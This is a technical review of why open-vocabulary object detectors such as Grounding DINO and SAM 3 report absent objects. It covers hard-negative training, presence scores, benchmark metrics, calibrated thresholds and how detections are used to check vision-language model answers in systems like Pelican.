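Users often put several names in a prompt because they want to find all of those things, which is a different situation from adding names that the detector may not report. Madaschi, Taherian and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–Language Models in Construction*, tested this with Grounding DINO on 144 images of 48 kinds of object, such as ladders, sprinklers and barriers. They used a confidence threshold of 0.25 and accepted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.25, because many of the objects were small:

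| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one present object | 0.448 | 0.752 | 0.561 |
| several present objects | 0.446 | 0.716 | 0.550 |
| several present objects and one absent | 0.447 | 0.737 | 0.557 |

Indoors, using several names raised F1 from 0.547 to 0.577, mainly because the detector found more of the objects. Outdoors, F1 fell from 0.575 to 0.520. The researchers suggest that the names interfere with each other in cluttered outdoor scenes, but the differences are too small to mean much with so few images. The results do not contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because their extra names could not become labels, while each extra name on the construction site was another possible wrong label.

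The absent name barely changed precision, even though the researchers chose it because the object it names looks similar to something in the image. This fits the finding that absent names do less damage when the prompt also names something present. They can still cause false positives, though. In one image, the detector correctly found a generator but labeled another object "duct".

The single-name prompts always named something in the image, so the study doesn't measure what happens when the only object named is absent. Even with these favourable prompts, more than half of the boxes were wrong. Wording had a larger effect than the number of names. Synonyms did almost as well as the everyday term, but technical terms from industry standards lowered F1 to 0.483, and full definitions lowered it to 0.314.

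### Training as a second cause

The calculation with "tractor" as the only token is too simple, because a real prompt contains other tokens. Grounding DINO's text encoder, BERT, adds a marker at each end of the text, and full stops separate the names. If one of these tokens had a logit of 0 in the worked example, it would receive 95% of the attention and there would be no false tractor. The existing tokens evidently don't receive enough attention, since adding sinks makes such a difference. The full stop may not be neutral either, because the text encoder can blend the meaning of "tractor" into it.

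Training could explain why the markers do not work as sinks. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes how language models learn to use the first token of a text as a sink. When an attention head is not needed for a text, the first token receives nearly all of that head's attention, which effectively switches the head off. A detector trained almost entirely on prompts with a match rarely needs to switch a head off, so it may not learn to do so.

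Weights that add up to 1 also don't make a false positive inevitable. The feature enhancer blends image information into the text vectors too, so after its first layer the vector for "tractor" depends partly on the photograph. With suitable training, the network could in principle learn to mark a name as unmatched and later give it a low score.

Comparing early-fusion with late-interaction detectors cannot show how much of the problem is due to the architecture, because their training data also differ and some models, including YOLO-World and OV-DINO, have traits of both groups. Ruis and colleagues count OV-DINO as late interaction, but the title of its paper includes the phrase "language-aware selective fusion". When Zhang and colleagues removed an object's name from YOLO-World's fusion layers, wrong labels became 12.8 percentage points more likely. The same test had no effect on OWLv2,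 whose image features do not depend on the text. A detector can therefore mix some text into its image features and still produce few background false positives.

Grounding DINO's results also suggest that training matters. It lost far less AP on POPE than on LVIS, even though its fusion layers were the same in both tests. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to training on COCO. However, Liu and colleagues, who built Grounding DINO, trained the small models in their main comparison on Objects365 and captioned images, without COCO. If Ruis and colleagues used one of these models, any benefit from training came from familiar classes rather than familiar images, since Objects365 includes nearly all of COCO's classes.

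*The Cost of Omission* also reports that shortening the prompt from 80 names to eight lowered AP50 by 16.2 points for the large version of Grounding DINO and 8.9 for the small version, but by only 3.0 for a medium version trained solely on COCO. The text still had a strong influence inside the medium version, where removing an object's own name made a wrong label 13 percentage points more likely, compared with 16 for the large version in the same test. Training on COCO seems to have limited the drop in AP50 without removing the text's influence.

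Ruis and colleagues recommend building future early-fusion detectors with gated attention, which lets the network scale down an attention layer's output when no prompted name is relevant. This would remove the need to choose sinks for each model. But the network would still have to learn when to scale the output down, which requires training images that contain none of the objects named in the prompt.

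## Training a detector to decide whether an object is present

A box's score usually reflects both whether the named object is in the image and whether the box shows it. Detectors get little training in judging whether the object is present, because nearly every training image contains something named in the prompt. Developers can add training examples in which the named object is absent, or give the network a separate output for presence. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, uses both methods.

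### More absent names in training

When a training prompt names an object that isn't in the image, the target score for every candidate box is 0. Training then lowers a high "tractor" score on a golden retriever, just as it lowers a high "couch" score on an unlabelled pillow.

*Grounding DINO 1.5* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to Grounding DINO and reports new zero-shot records on COCO and LVIS. Ruis and colleagues say that Grounding DINO's developers greatly increased the number of negative examples when training this successor, but argue that the approach cannot scale because there are too many possible pairs of an image and the name of an absent object. They still found it very easy to provoke confident false boxes from the later models, one of which labelled a red panda "jenga blocks".

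The red panda example shows that the problem remained after the extra training, but a few chosen cases can't show how much rarer it became. The objection also depends on the assumption that a detector learns little about pairs it has not seen. SAM 3 is a good test of that assumption because its developers used names of absent objects on a much larger scale and measured the effect.

### A separate score for presence

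*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and returns a box and an outline for every matching object. Six layers mix the phrase into the image features, so SAM 3 is an early-fusion detector like Grounding DINO. A decoder then refines 200 candidates, called queries.

The decoder also processes one extra vector, the presence token, which has no region of its own. A small network turns it into the presence score, an estimate of the probability that the phrase applies anywhere in the image. Each query estimates how likely its region is to match, assuming that the phrase does apply somewhere. The final score is the product:

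$$p(\text{query matches}) = p(\text{query matches} \mid \text{phrase applies}) \times p(\text{phrase applies})$$

The researchers separate the two estimates because recognising a thing may require the whole image, while drawing a box around it requires attention to local detail. Here is how the product would work with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.5:

| Photograph | Prompt | Region | Presence score | Region's own score | Final score |
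|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog on grass | "dog" | dog | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| dog on grass | "tractor" | dog | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| farm with a distant tractor | "tractor" | tractor | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

In the second row, the dog gets 0.80 for "tractor" because it would be the most likely region if the photograph contained a tractor. The low presence score removes the box. In the third row, the query has found a real tractor, but the presence score is too low, so the user sees no box. Because all queries share the presence score, one mistake in it can remove every correct box.

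The presence token is trained on every image to predict whether the phrase applies, but the queries' scores are trained only on images where it does. For the prompt "tractor", the photograph of the dog therefore trains the presence token to give a low score but isn't used to train the dog's own score. A user who already knows that the object is there, for instance when counting sheep in a flock, can set the presence score to 1.

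### Finding hard negatives

Most absent names are too easy to teach the model much. If it already returns nothing for "submarine" on a photograph of a cat, the loss is close to zero. Carion and colleagues therefore looked for hard negatives, names of absent things that the model tends to report, and they used the model's own errors to find them:

1. They start from a phrase that does apply, such as "gray Siamese cat", and the outline of the cat.
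2. They look up related concepts in a hierarchy of 22.4 million entries built from the database Wikidata. This produces names such as "tabby cat", "Chihuahua" and "dog". A language model that can also process images suggests other things that look similar.
3. They run the current version of SAM 3 with each name and discard the name if the model returns nothing.
4. If it returns an outline, they compare this with the outline of the Siamese cat and keep the name only if the two overlap enough.

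The last step guards against false negatives in the training data. If SAM 3 detects a "dog" across the room, there may be one there, but if the detection covers the Siamese cat, it is almost certainly a mistake. People or a second model then check the result, and the researchers repeat the process as SAM 3 improves.

Ruis and colleagues' main training set has 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 146 million labelled image-phrase pairs. In 88.5% of the labelled pairs, the phrase does not apply to the image. Only about seven in a million possible pairs are labelled, so they are right that nobody could label every pair.

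The researchers also add slurs and phrases such as "a smart person" as negatives, labeling them absent so that the model won't apply them to people. An empty result for such a phrase doesn't mean that the phrase describes nobody in the image.

### Scoring presence and location

To test the model, Meta built a benchmark called SA-Co. Its most carefully labelled part, SA-Co/Gold, has about 169,000 image-phrase pairs, and in 84.4% of them the phrase matches nothing in the image. The evaluation ignores predictions that score 0.5 or less, so unlike AP, it depends on whether the scores are usable at a fixed threshold.

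The first measure treats each pair as a yes-or-no question. The answer is "yes" if the detector returns anything at all, wherever it is. Counting true and false positives and negatives in this way gives the image-level Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The score is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. It counts true negatives, so a detector gets credit for returning nothing when prompted for a tractor that isn't in the image.

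The second measure, F1 on positives, uses only the pairs in which the phrase applies. It counts matched and unmatched objects and computes $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, averaged over the same ten IoU thresholds as COCO's AP. The main score, cgF1 (classification-gated F1), is the product of the two measures, multiplied by 100.

Suppose three detectors each answer 100 prompts, 20 for present things and 80 for absent ones:

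| Detector | Present, reported | Present, missed | Absent, reported | Absent, rejected | MCC | F1 on positives | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eager | 19 | 1 | 60 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 14 |
| careful | 15 | 5 | 4 | 76 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 43 |
| silent | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector that reports objects more readily is better at finding them, but its score is a third of the more selective detector's. The detector that never reports an object has no false positives but scores 0, because its MCC is zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. A missed object lowers both factors of the score, while a false box for an absent object lowers only the MCC.

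### Hard negatives or the presence token

Carion and colleagues trained versions of SAM 3 with different numbers of hard negatives per image. In another experiment, they trained it with and without the presence token. These are the results on SA-Co/Gold, with F1 as a percentage:

| Version | MCC | F1 on positives | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no hard negatives | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 per image | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
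| 15 per image | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 per image | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| without presence token | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| with presence token | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |

Training with hard negatives raised the MCC by 0.24, and the first five per image accounted for three quarters of that gain. F1 on positives barely changed, so the model got better at deciding whether an object was present but located objects about as well as before. The presence token raised the MCC by 0.05 and lowered F1 by two points, for a net gain of 1.5 in cgF1.

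The training examples therefore seem to matter more than the extra output. The researchers warn that figures from different experiments are not directly comparable, and the hard-negative experiment used a smaller model and shorter training. The presence token also started from a higher MCC, which left less room for improvement. People reach 0.94 on this benchmark. Using 30 hard negatives closed about half of the remaining gap to that score, and the presence token closed nearly a third. The presence token also depends on negatives, since without absent names in training it could learn to answer "yes" every time.

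Leaving the queries' scores alone when the phrase is absent helped slightly. When the researchers pushed those scores towards zero as well, as ordinary detectors do, cgF1 fell from 54.0 to 52.2. Training directly on the product of the two scores raised cgF1 to 54.9 but made the scores harder to use separately.

These results weaken the claim that training on negatives cannot scale, because the model saw a tiny share of the possible pairs and still learned something about the rest. However, only 7% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold are missing from SAM 3's training data, so this part of the benchmark mostly tests familiar phrases on new images. In another part, SA-Co/Bronze, 57% of the phrases are new. SAM 3 scores 47.1 for boxes there, and the next-best detector in the comparison scores 14.3. This is better evidence that the skill carries over to new phrases, though SAM 3 also trained on data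 from the same five sources as SA-Co/Bronze.

### Results on SA-Co/Gold

The table shows the cgF1 of each detector's boxes. Carion and colleagues give the two components for outlines, which they obtained from the box-only detectors by passing the boxes to an earlier SAM model:

| Detector | cgF1, boxes | MCC | F1 on positives, outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, small | 3.4 | 0.15 | 16.2 |
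| LLMDet, large | 6.8 | 0.21 | 27.3 |
| OWLv2 | 16.9 | 0.46 | 36.8 |
| DINO-X | 22.5 | 0.38 | 55.2 |
| SAM 3 | 55.7 | 0.82 | 66.1 |
| people | 74.0 | 0.94 | 77.0 |

A version of OWLv2 that had partly trained on LVIS scored 24.5, the best result apart from SAM 3's.

LLMDet has a higher AP on COCO than OWLv2, 55.6 against 38.2, but less than half its MCC here. This agrees with the finding that early-fusion detectors lose most when the prompted object is absent. DINO-X, a later model from the group behind Grounding DINO, locates objects much better than OWLv2 but is worse at deciding whether they are present. SAM 3 also mixes text into its image features and has a high MCC, so early fusion doesn't rule one out.

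A detector with an MCC of 0.82 can still make a fair number of errors. Given the benchmark's share of absent phrases, it would score about 0.82 if, for example, it reported 90% of the present things and 4% of the absent ones. At that rate, checking a photograph for 100 absent things would produce about four false reports. The number could be lower in ordinary use, because many of the benchmark's absent phrases are harder to reject than "tractor" for a photograph of a dog.

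Meta built both SAM 3 and the SA-Co/Gold benchmark, which probably gives SAM 3 an advantage. The training and test images come partly from the same sources, and annotators labelled them by the same procedure. The researchers also chose the thresholds for Grounding DINO, LLMDet and OWLv2 on LVIS, and those thresholds may be too low for a test in which most phrases are absent. SAM 3's large lead on SA-Co/Gold nearly disappears on LVIS, where it has a cgF1 of 40.6 for boxes and the large LLMDet has 39.3.

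In another respect, the comparison favored the older detectors. Grounding DINO and LLMDet were given 30 phrases at a time because the researchers found that this worked much better than giving them one. SAM 3 was given a single phrase, which is the condition in which the false tractor detection appears.

People don't always agree on whether something is present either. Three annotators independently labelled part of SA-Co/Gold, and in one example they disagreed on whether a vehicle was a "Jeep". On a subset with three sets of labels, randomly paired annotators had an MCC of 0.87. The MCC rose to 0.99 when the researchers picked the two annotators who agreed best on each image. The scores in the table use the more lenient method, which compares each prediction with the annotation that fits it best.

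### Independent tests of SAM 3

Some later tests by researchers outside the SAM 3 project show the error in the third row of the worked example. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that on Trans10K, a set of photographs of transparent objects, the presence score accepted "glass" in 93% of the images and "seethrough object" in 1%. Without the presence score, SAM 3's map of the matching pixels was nearly as accurate for "seethrough object" (IoU 0.84) as for "glass" (0.88), so the presence score was rejecting a prompt for objects the network had located.

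The same happened with "camouflaged object", which SAM 3 accepted in only 2% of the images in a dataset of camouflaged animals. In all 18 pairs the study compared, SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often than the descriptive phrase. An empty result is therefore weaker evidence of absence when the prompt is an unusual description. Setting the presence score to 1 recovers much of the loss from such rejections, but the model can then no longer report that an object is absent.

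Unfamiliar images cause similar problems. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) used only SAM 3's presence score to sort 10,000 aerial photographs into 30 types of scene, choosing the type with the highest score. SAM 3 classified 37% correctly, while CLIP, which compares whole images with text, reached 69%. SAM 3 recognised every parking lot but no churches or schools. The researchers suggest that it learned what a church looks like from the ground. The test is also harsh, because scene types such as "school" are not quite what SAM 3 was built to find.

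They also measured how much false boxes for absent classes lower AP, using aerial photographs with 20 classes of object. They gave SAM 3 the name of every class, plus a box around one real example of each class present in the image. The AP was 65.1, and deleting every box for an absent class raised it to only 65.9. The effect was small probably because the example boxes gave the correct detections high scores. With names alone, SAM 3's AP was 11.7, which was still better than the four other open-vocabulary detectors in the comparison, including Grounding DINO and OWLv2.

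*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) measures false positives more directly. The method takes the boxes of a detector trained on the 20 Pascal VOC classes and prompts SAM 3 with each box's label to see whether it finds the same object. For COCO images meant to contain none of those classes, SAM 3 wrongly confirmed 6.6% of the boxes, at a setting that rejected 5% of the boxes on known objects. Only 0.27 percentage points of that 5% were real objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm, and the rest were mistakes by the detector. At least one apparent false confirmation was correct, because the image contained an overlooked bottle. The test is also demanding, since the first detector had already wrongly predicted every label that SAM 3 was given for these images.

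Meta's page for a later version, *SAM 3.1*, describes faster tracking of many objects in video and mentions no change to the presence score.

### Absence as a lack of evidence

A model can also learn to recognise absence without a separate presence output. *PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small trained network to CLIP and keeps CLIP's own weights fixed. Instead of drawing boxes, the system divides an image into 196 patches and estimates which ones belong to the thing a phrase describes.

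For each patch, the network outputs an amount of evidence for membership, $e^+$, and an amount against it, $e^-$. These set the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability:

$$\alpha = 1 + e^+ \qquad \beta = 1 + e^- \qquad \mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The mean $\mu$ is the estimated share of the patch that belongs to the object. The sum $s = \alpha + \beta$ grows with the total evidence and is 2 when there is none. Take a photograph of a dog, again with invented numbers:

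| Phrase | Patch | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | dog's back | 12 | 2 | 0.86 | 14 |
| "dog" | grass | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 10 |
| "tractor" | dog's back | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| "tractor" | grass | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 2.3 |

The absence score is $-\max s$, so the system treats a phrase as absent if no patch has much evidence in either direction. Nautiyal and colleagues train all patches to stay close to $\alpha = \beta = 1$ when the phrase has no match. Training every patch to confidently reject an absent "tractor" would not distinguish an absent object from ordinary background, because grass patches also confidently reject "dog" when a dog is present.

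In tests on COCO photographs, the system's threshold was set on separate validation data to keep at least 90% of the phrases that had a match in the photograph. The system kept 93% of the matching phrases in the test on people and 87% in the test on other objects. It also let through about a third of the phrases without a match, so it is a fairly weak filter by itself.

PROVE was also tested on how well its score ranks absent phrases above present ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.85 for people and 0.81 for objects. A similar network that gave each patch a single ordinary score, but was also trained on absent phrases, reached 0.82 and 0.79. Removing the training term for absent phrases lowered PROVE's scores to 0.56 and 0.57. As with SAM 3, most of the ability seems to come from training on absent things, with a smaller gain from how the model represents the answer.

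### Thresholds with a guarantee

Once a detector is trained, someone still has to choose a threshold. Conformal risk control is a way to choose one from labelled images so that the average rate of a chosen error stays below a target. Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, apply it to models that accept new names after calibration. They mostly study segmenters, which label pixels, and keep every label that scores above the threshold. The loss $L_i(t)$ is the share of the labelled pixels in image $i$ whose correct label is missed at threshold $t$. With $n$ labelled images and a target $\alpha$, the method takes the highest threshold that satisfies

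$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 images and a target of 10%, the losses may add up to at most 9, because (9 + 1)/100 = 0.10. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 10%. This requires the new image to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning roughly that it could have been one of them, so a threshold calibrated on street photographs has no guarantee on aerial ones. The guarantee also applies only to the average loss, and the loss on an individual image can be higher than 10%.

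Adding names can break a calibrated threshold's guarantee, because in many models the score for one name depends on the others. When Munim and colleagues raised the number of names from 150 to 845, a threshold calibrated for a 10% miss rate had a miss rate of up to 15.4% in one family of segmenters. They instead score every name against a fixed bank of reference names, so its score no longer depends on what else the user requests. The original threshold then keeps its guarantee for the original names, whichever names the user adds.

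Bounding the average miss rate for the added names requires a further assumption, that the names with labels are a random sample of all the names users may request. In practice, dataset builders label common things first. When the original names were a benchmark's usual classes, one segmenter missed 17.6% to 22.3% of the pixels with added labels, compared with the target of 10%.

The researchers also converted three Grounding DINO detectors, calibrating on COCO's 80 class names and then expanding the list to 1,204. In this test, the original detectors already kept misses within the target at their old threshold, so they didn't need the fix for that purpose. Conversion made detection about six times faster because the image part of the network no longer had to rerun for every group of names. But it also left more objects from the added classes without any overlapping box, and the share of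 added-class objects whose top label was correct fell from 24–34% to 15–17%.

The guarantee limits missed labels but not false positives. A system that kept every label for every pixel would satisfy it, and the calculation excludes images without any of the original labels. In principle, the same method could limit background false positives, with a loss of 1 whenever the detector draws a box for an object that isn't in the image and 0 otherwise. Calibration would require images and names of absent objects like those in actual use, and the resulting threshold might be so high that the detector misses most real tractors.

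## Detections as evidence for statements about an image

People and programs often run a detector to check a statement such as "there is a truck in the yard". How strongly a box labeled "truck" supports the statement depends on how often the detector outputs such a box when there is a truck and how often it does so when there isn't.

### What a box is worth

The likelihood ratio of a detection is the first of these rates divided by the second:

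$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{box} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{box} \mid \text{absent})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the box is equally likely whether or not there is a truck, so it is not evidence for or against one. To update the initial probability of a truck, one converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose that 20% of the photographs in a collection show a truck, so the initial odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A closed-vocabulary detector reports a truck in 90% of the photographs that have one and in 3% of those that don't. The ratio of these rates is 30, so a detection raises the odds to 7.5 and the probability to 0.88. An open-vocabulary detector has rates of 85% and 27%, a ratio of 3.1, so a detection raises the probability to 0.44. These rates are illustrative, though Grounding DINO did report a person in 27% of forest images without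 people.

The same calculation in counts, for 1,000 photographs:

| Detector | Reports among 200 photographs with a truck | Reports among 800 without | Probability that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 180 | 24 | 0.88 |
| open | 170 | 216 | 0.44 |

The detectors find almost the same number of trucks, so nearly all the difference comes from false reports. If the open detector found every truck but still had a false-report rate of 27%, the probability would rise only from 0.44 to 0.48. Cutting the false-report rate to 3% without finding any more trucks would raise it to 0.88.

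The last column is the precision for whole images, which depends on how common trucks are. If only 2% of the photographs showed a truck, a report from the closed detector would be right 38% of the time and a report from the open detector 6% of the time. The likelihood ratios would still be 30 and 3.1 if the photographs were otherwise similar. Precision measured on one collection therefore doesn't apply to another where the object is rarer, even if the detector behaves the same way.

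A detector's confidence score contains more information than the fact that a box passed the threshold. The open detector's rates could break down like this, again with invented numbers:

| Highest score for "truck" | Photographs with a truck | Photographs without | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.6 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 to 0.6 | 35% | 22% | 1.6 | 0.28 |
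| no box | 15% | 73% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

A program that records only whether the detector returned a box merges the first two rows, so it treats a box scored 0.36, which is nearly worthless as evidence, the same as one scored 0.9.

### What silence is worth

The absence of a box has a likelihood ratio too:

$$\mathrm{LR}_{\text{silence}} = \frac{P(\text{no box} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{no box} \mid \text{absent})}$$

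When the closed detector reports no truck, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.97, or about 0.10, which lowers the probability of a truck from 0.2 to 0.025. When the open detector reports no truck, the ratio is 0.21, which lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05. Either result is good evidence that there is no truck.

For a tractor, which is not on its list, the closed detector's silence has a ratio of 1/1, and the probability stays at 0.2.

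A "truck" box may be weak evidence that an image contains a tractor, since the detector might give a tractor that label. But real trucks get the same label, and anyone using this evidence would first have to measure how often tractors get it.

How much a lack of detections lowers the probability that an object is present also depends on the object's size and surroundings. A detector that finds 90% of trucks overall might find only half of those in the far distance. If it detects no truck on the horizon, that result is 0.50/0.97, or 0.52, times as likely with a truck there as without one, and the probability of a truck falls only from 0.2 to 0.11.

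### Pelican, from an answer to a table of boxes

Pelican, the 2024 system of Sahu and colleagues, uses both kinds of detector to check the answers of vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. These models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture, an error known as hallucination. Pelican takes an image, a question and a model's answer, and processes them in five steps:

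1. The language model GPT-4o combines the question and the answer into a claim, such as "The disposable coffee cups are upside down on the nightstand".
2. GPT-4o lists the physical objects in the claim, here cups and a nightstand. Detectors look for each one, and a program enters their boxes in a table.
3. GPT-4o splits the claim into sub-claims, each with a question. A claim about a black dog on the left and a brown dog on the right becomes one sub-claim about whether there are dogs, two about their positions and two about their colours. Named variables such as "dog_left" ensure that the question about colour concerns the same dog as the question about position.
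4. For each question, GPT-4o writes a short Python program that can search the table, compare boxes or call another model. Existence and counting depend on the detectors' boxes. For colour, the program can crop the image to the dog's box and pass it to LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model. Each program can also use the answers to earlier questions.
5. GPT-4o reads the claim with all the answers, judges whether it is correct and rewrites it if it isn't.

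An error in the table can spread to later steps. If Grounding DINO labels a golden retriever "tractor", the table lists a tractor, and the sub-claim that the image contains a tractor passes. A program that needs the tractor's colour would then crop the image to the dog, and the next model might well give the colour as "golden".

It is unclear how much the confidence scores protect against this. The instructions for writing the programs describe a table with only two columns, the object's name and its box. However, Pelican's final step does take confidence into account, and in one example it rejected a false claim despite a wrong box that supported it. LLaVA-1.5 had mistaken a man's face paint for glasses, and Grounding DINO also reported glasses, but with low confidence.

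Splitting a claim makes each question easier, but the claim is true only if all its parts are. If three independent sub-claims each have a 0.88 probability of being true, the probability that all three are true is only 0.68. Pelican doesn't calculate this probability and instead uses GPT-4o to weigh the answers. Sahu and colleagues write that the system sometimes reaches the wrong verdict when its tools give conflicting answers.

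### The routing rule

Pelican chooses a detector for each object based on whether the object's name is on the class list of YOLOv9, a closed-vocabulary detector. If the name is on the list, Pelican relies on YOLOv9 and counts the object as absent if there is no box. Otherwise, it relies on Grounding DINO. On some benchmarks, DETR, another closed-vocabulary detector, replaces YOLOv9, and on one of them LLaVA-1.6 also checks the boxes.

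Sahu and colleagues designed the rule around the trade-off they had seen in their early experiments. Its merits are that it uses the detector with the higher likelihood ratio wherever there is a choice, and that it never counts the lack of a YOLOv9 detection as evidence when the class is outside YOLOv9's vocabulary.

But Pelican's rule treats a missing detection of a known class as proof of absence, which is too strong. Pelican starts from a probability well above 0.2, because a vision-language model has already reported the object, and these models are usually right. In a sample of questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks about one object at a time, 139 of LLaVA-1.6's 153 "yes" answers were correct, or 91%. Suppose YOLOv9 has the same rates as the closed detector above and its errors are unrelated to LLaVA's. Its failure to detect the object then lowers the probability that the object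 is present from 0.91 to 0.51, or about even. If YOLOv9 misses that kind of object half the time, the probability is still 0.84. The rule declares the object absent in both cases.

Sahu and colleagues report that YOLO and DETR often fail on very small objects and on objects outside their normal context. Failures on out-of-context objects are especially problematic when detections are used to check statements. If a vision-language model correctly describes a bird on a kitchen counter and YOLOv9 fails to detect the bird, Pelican is likely to replace the true statement with a false one.

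Wording causes a different kind of failure. GPT-4o is supposed to drop adjectives from object names but keep compound nouns whole. It sometimes shortened "sports ball" to "ball" and "bath towel" to "towel", even at a temperature of 0, which is meant to make its output repeatable.

COCO's 80 classes include "sports ball" but not "ball". If the program requires an exact match, it uses Grounding DINO to look for a "ball", so a box on the same ball in the same photograph is weaker evidence than if the program had looked for a "sports ball". YOLO and DETR have no class for towels, and Grounding DINO could detect a "bath towel" but not a "towel".

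Another of the researchers' examples may show the same problem. mPLUG-Owl had reported a potted plant in a photograph without one. Sahu and colleagues say that "potted plant" is not a YOLO or DETR class, so the question went to Grounding DINO, which drew a low-confidence box for the absent plant. The final step rejected the claim anyway. But "potted plant" is on COCO's list, so a detector with the usual COCO classes should have handled the question. A difference in spelling could explain the mismatch, since "pottedplant" is one word in some copies of the list. A table of synonyms and spellings would prevent many of these errors.

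### What Pelican achieved

Sahu and colleagues tested Pelican on five vision-language models that are now old. One test was MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open-ended questions about images. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, and an answer below 3 counts as a hallucination. Another was the existence test of the MME benchmark, which asks whether an object is in the image and has a maximum score of 200.

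| Model | Hallucination rate, original | Hallucination rate, with Pelican | Existence score, original | Existence score, with Pelican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.74 | 0.50 | 95 | 175 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.66 | 0.51 | 185 | 175 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 150 | 175 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 175 | 175 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 195 | 185 |

Pelican lowered the hallucination rate of all five models. For LLaVA-1.6, the best of them, the rate fell from 0.41 to 0.38, or about three fewer hallucinated answers out of 96, and the average rating fell from 3.24 to 3.04. The researchers also compared Pelican's 0.38 with the 0.52 of Volcano, the best earlier correction method they tested. Most of that gap comes from LLaVA-1.6, whose rate was already 0.41 without Pelican.

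The existence scores of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.6 fell with Pelican, although detectors should be most reliable on questions about existence. The drops are small. The test has two questions for each of 30 images, and a single mistake lowers the score by five points, so each model made about two more mistakes with Pelican than without it.

Four of the five models have exactly the same existence score with Pelican, probably because Pelican's verdict on a yes-or-no question about an object depends on its own tools and hardly at all on the answer it is checking. Pelican replaces the answer, which helps a model that is less accurate than the tools and harms one that is more accurate.

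The POPE results show this more clearly, because three different models gave identical results with Pelican. The sample had 300 questions, half of them about objects that were present. The published precision and recall are enough to recover the counts and the likelihood ratios:

| System | "Yes" when present, of 150 | "Yes" when absent, of 150 | Ratio of a "yes" | Ratio of a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
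| mPLUG-Owl2 | 138 | 46 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| InstructBLIP | 131 | 23 | 5.7 | 0.15 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 139 | 14 | 9.9 | 0.08 |
| any of the three with Pelican | 132 | 9 | 14.7 | 0.13 |

A "yes" from Pelican is stronger evidence than a "yes" from any of the models alone, but its "no" is weaker evidence than LLaVA-1.6's. Pelican made five fewer false reports than LLaVA-1.6 but missed seven more real objects. A rule that treats a missing box as proof of absence would tend to have this effect, though other parts of the system could also have caused it.

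Differences of this size may not mean much, because an estimated 8.5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong (Mohammad and Younis, 2026, *Shift-Reliance Alignment*). Pelican's answers differed from the labels 9% of the time.

Pelican's boxes seem to help more with counting objects and judging their positions. With Pelican, LLaVA-1.6's MME score rose from 155 to 172 for counting and from 138 to 178 for position, and InstructBLIP's counting score rose from 58 to 153.

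None of these results show how much the routing rule contributed. Sahu and colleagues tested versions without the named variables and without access to earlier answers, and one with an older question-answering model, but every version used the same rule. A useful comparison would be to run Pelican with Grounding DINO alone, with YOLOv9 alone, and with a rule that falls back on Grounding DINO whenever YOLOv9 finds nothing.

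Checking was also slow. Checking one MMHal-Bench question took almost six minutes and cost 23 cents, while LLaVA-1.5 needed about a second to answer one. The simpler existence questions each took 2.3 seconds and cost about a cent. The researchers had not optimised the system for speed.

### Detectors as a source of training labels

More recent projects use detectors to prepare training data for vision-language models. Here a wrong detection can teach the model something false.

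Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, wanted to train models to reject false assumptions in questions such as "What is the color of the chair?" when the image has no chair. They needed many images with known lists of present and absent objects. A language model turned captions into descriptions for an image generator, and listed objects to include and plausible ones to leave out. Image generators don't always follow instructions, so the researchers used Grounding DINO to check which objects had appeared. They kept 27,470 images, each with at least one present and one absent object.

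No second model checked Grounding DINO's results for these images, but this is less risky than it sounds because the instructions to the generator are already good evidence. Suppose that 90% of the requested objects appear, as do 10% of the objects the generator was told to leave out. With the illustrative detection rate of 85% and false-positive rate of 27%, a box on a requested object raises the probability that it is there from 0.90 to 0.97. The absence of a box for an excluded object lowers its probability from 0.10 to 0.02. When the detector's result matches the instructions, the label is very probably right.

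When the detector's output contradicts the request, it should not decide the label. Under the same assumptions, a requested object without a box is still present with probability 0.65, and an excluded object with a box is present with probability only 0.26. Reversing the labels of such objects would therefore usually introduce an error, but leaving them out of the training data does little harm.

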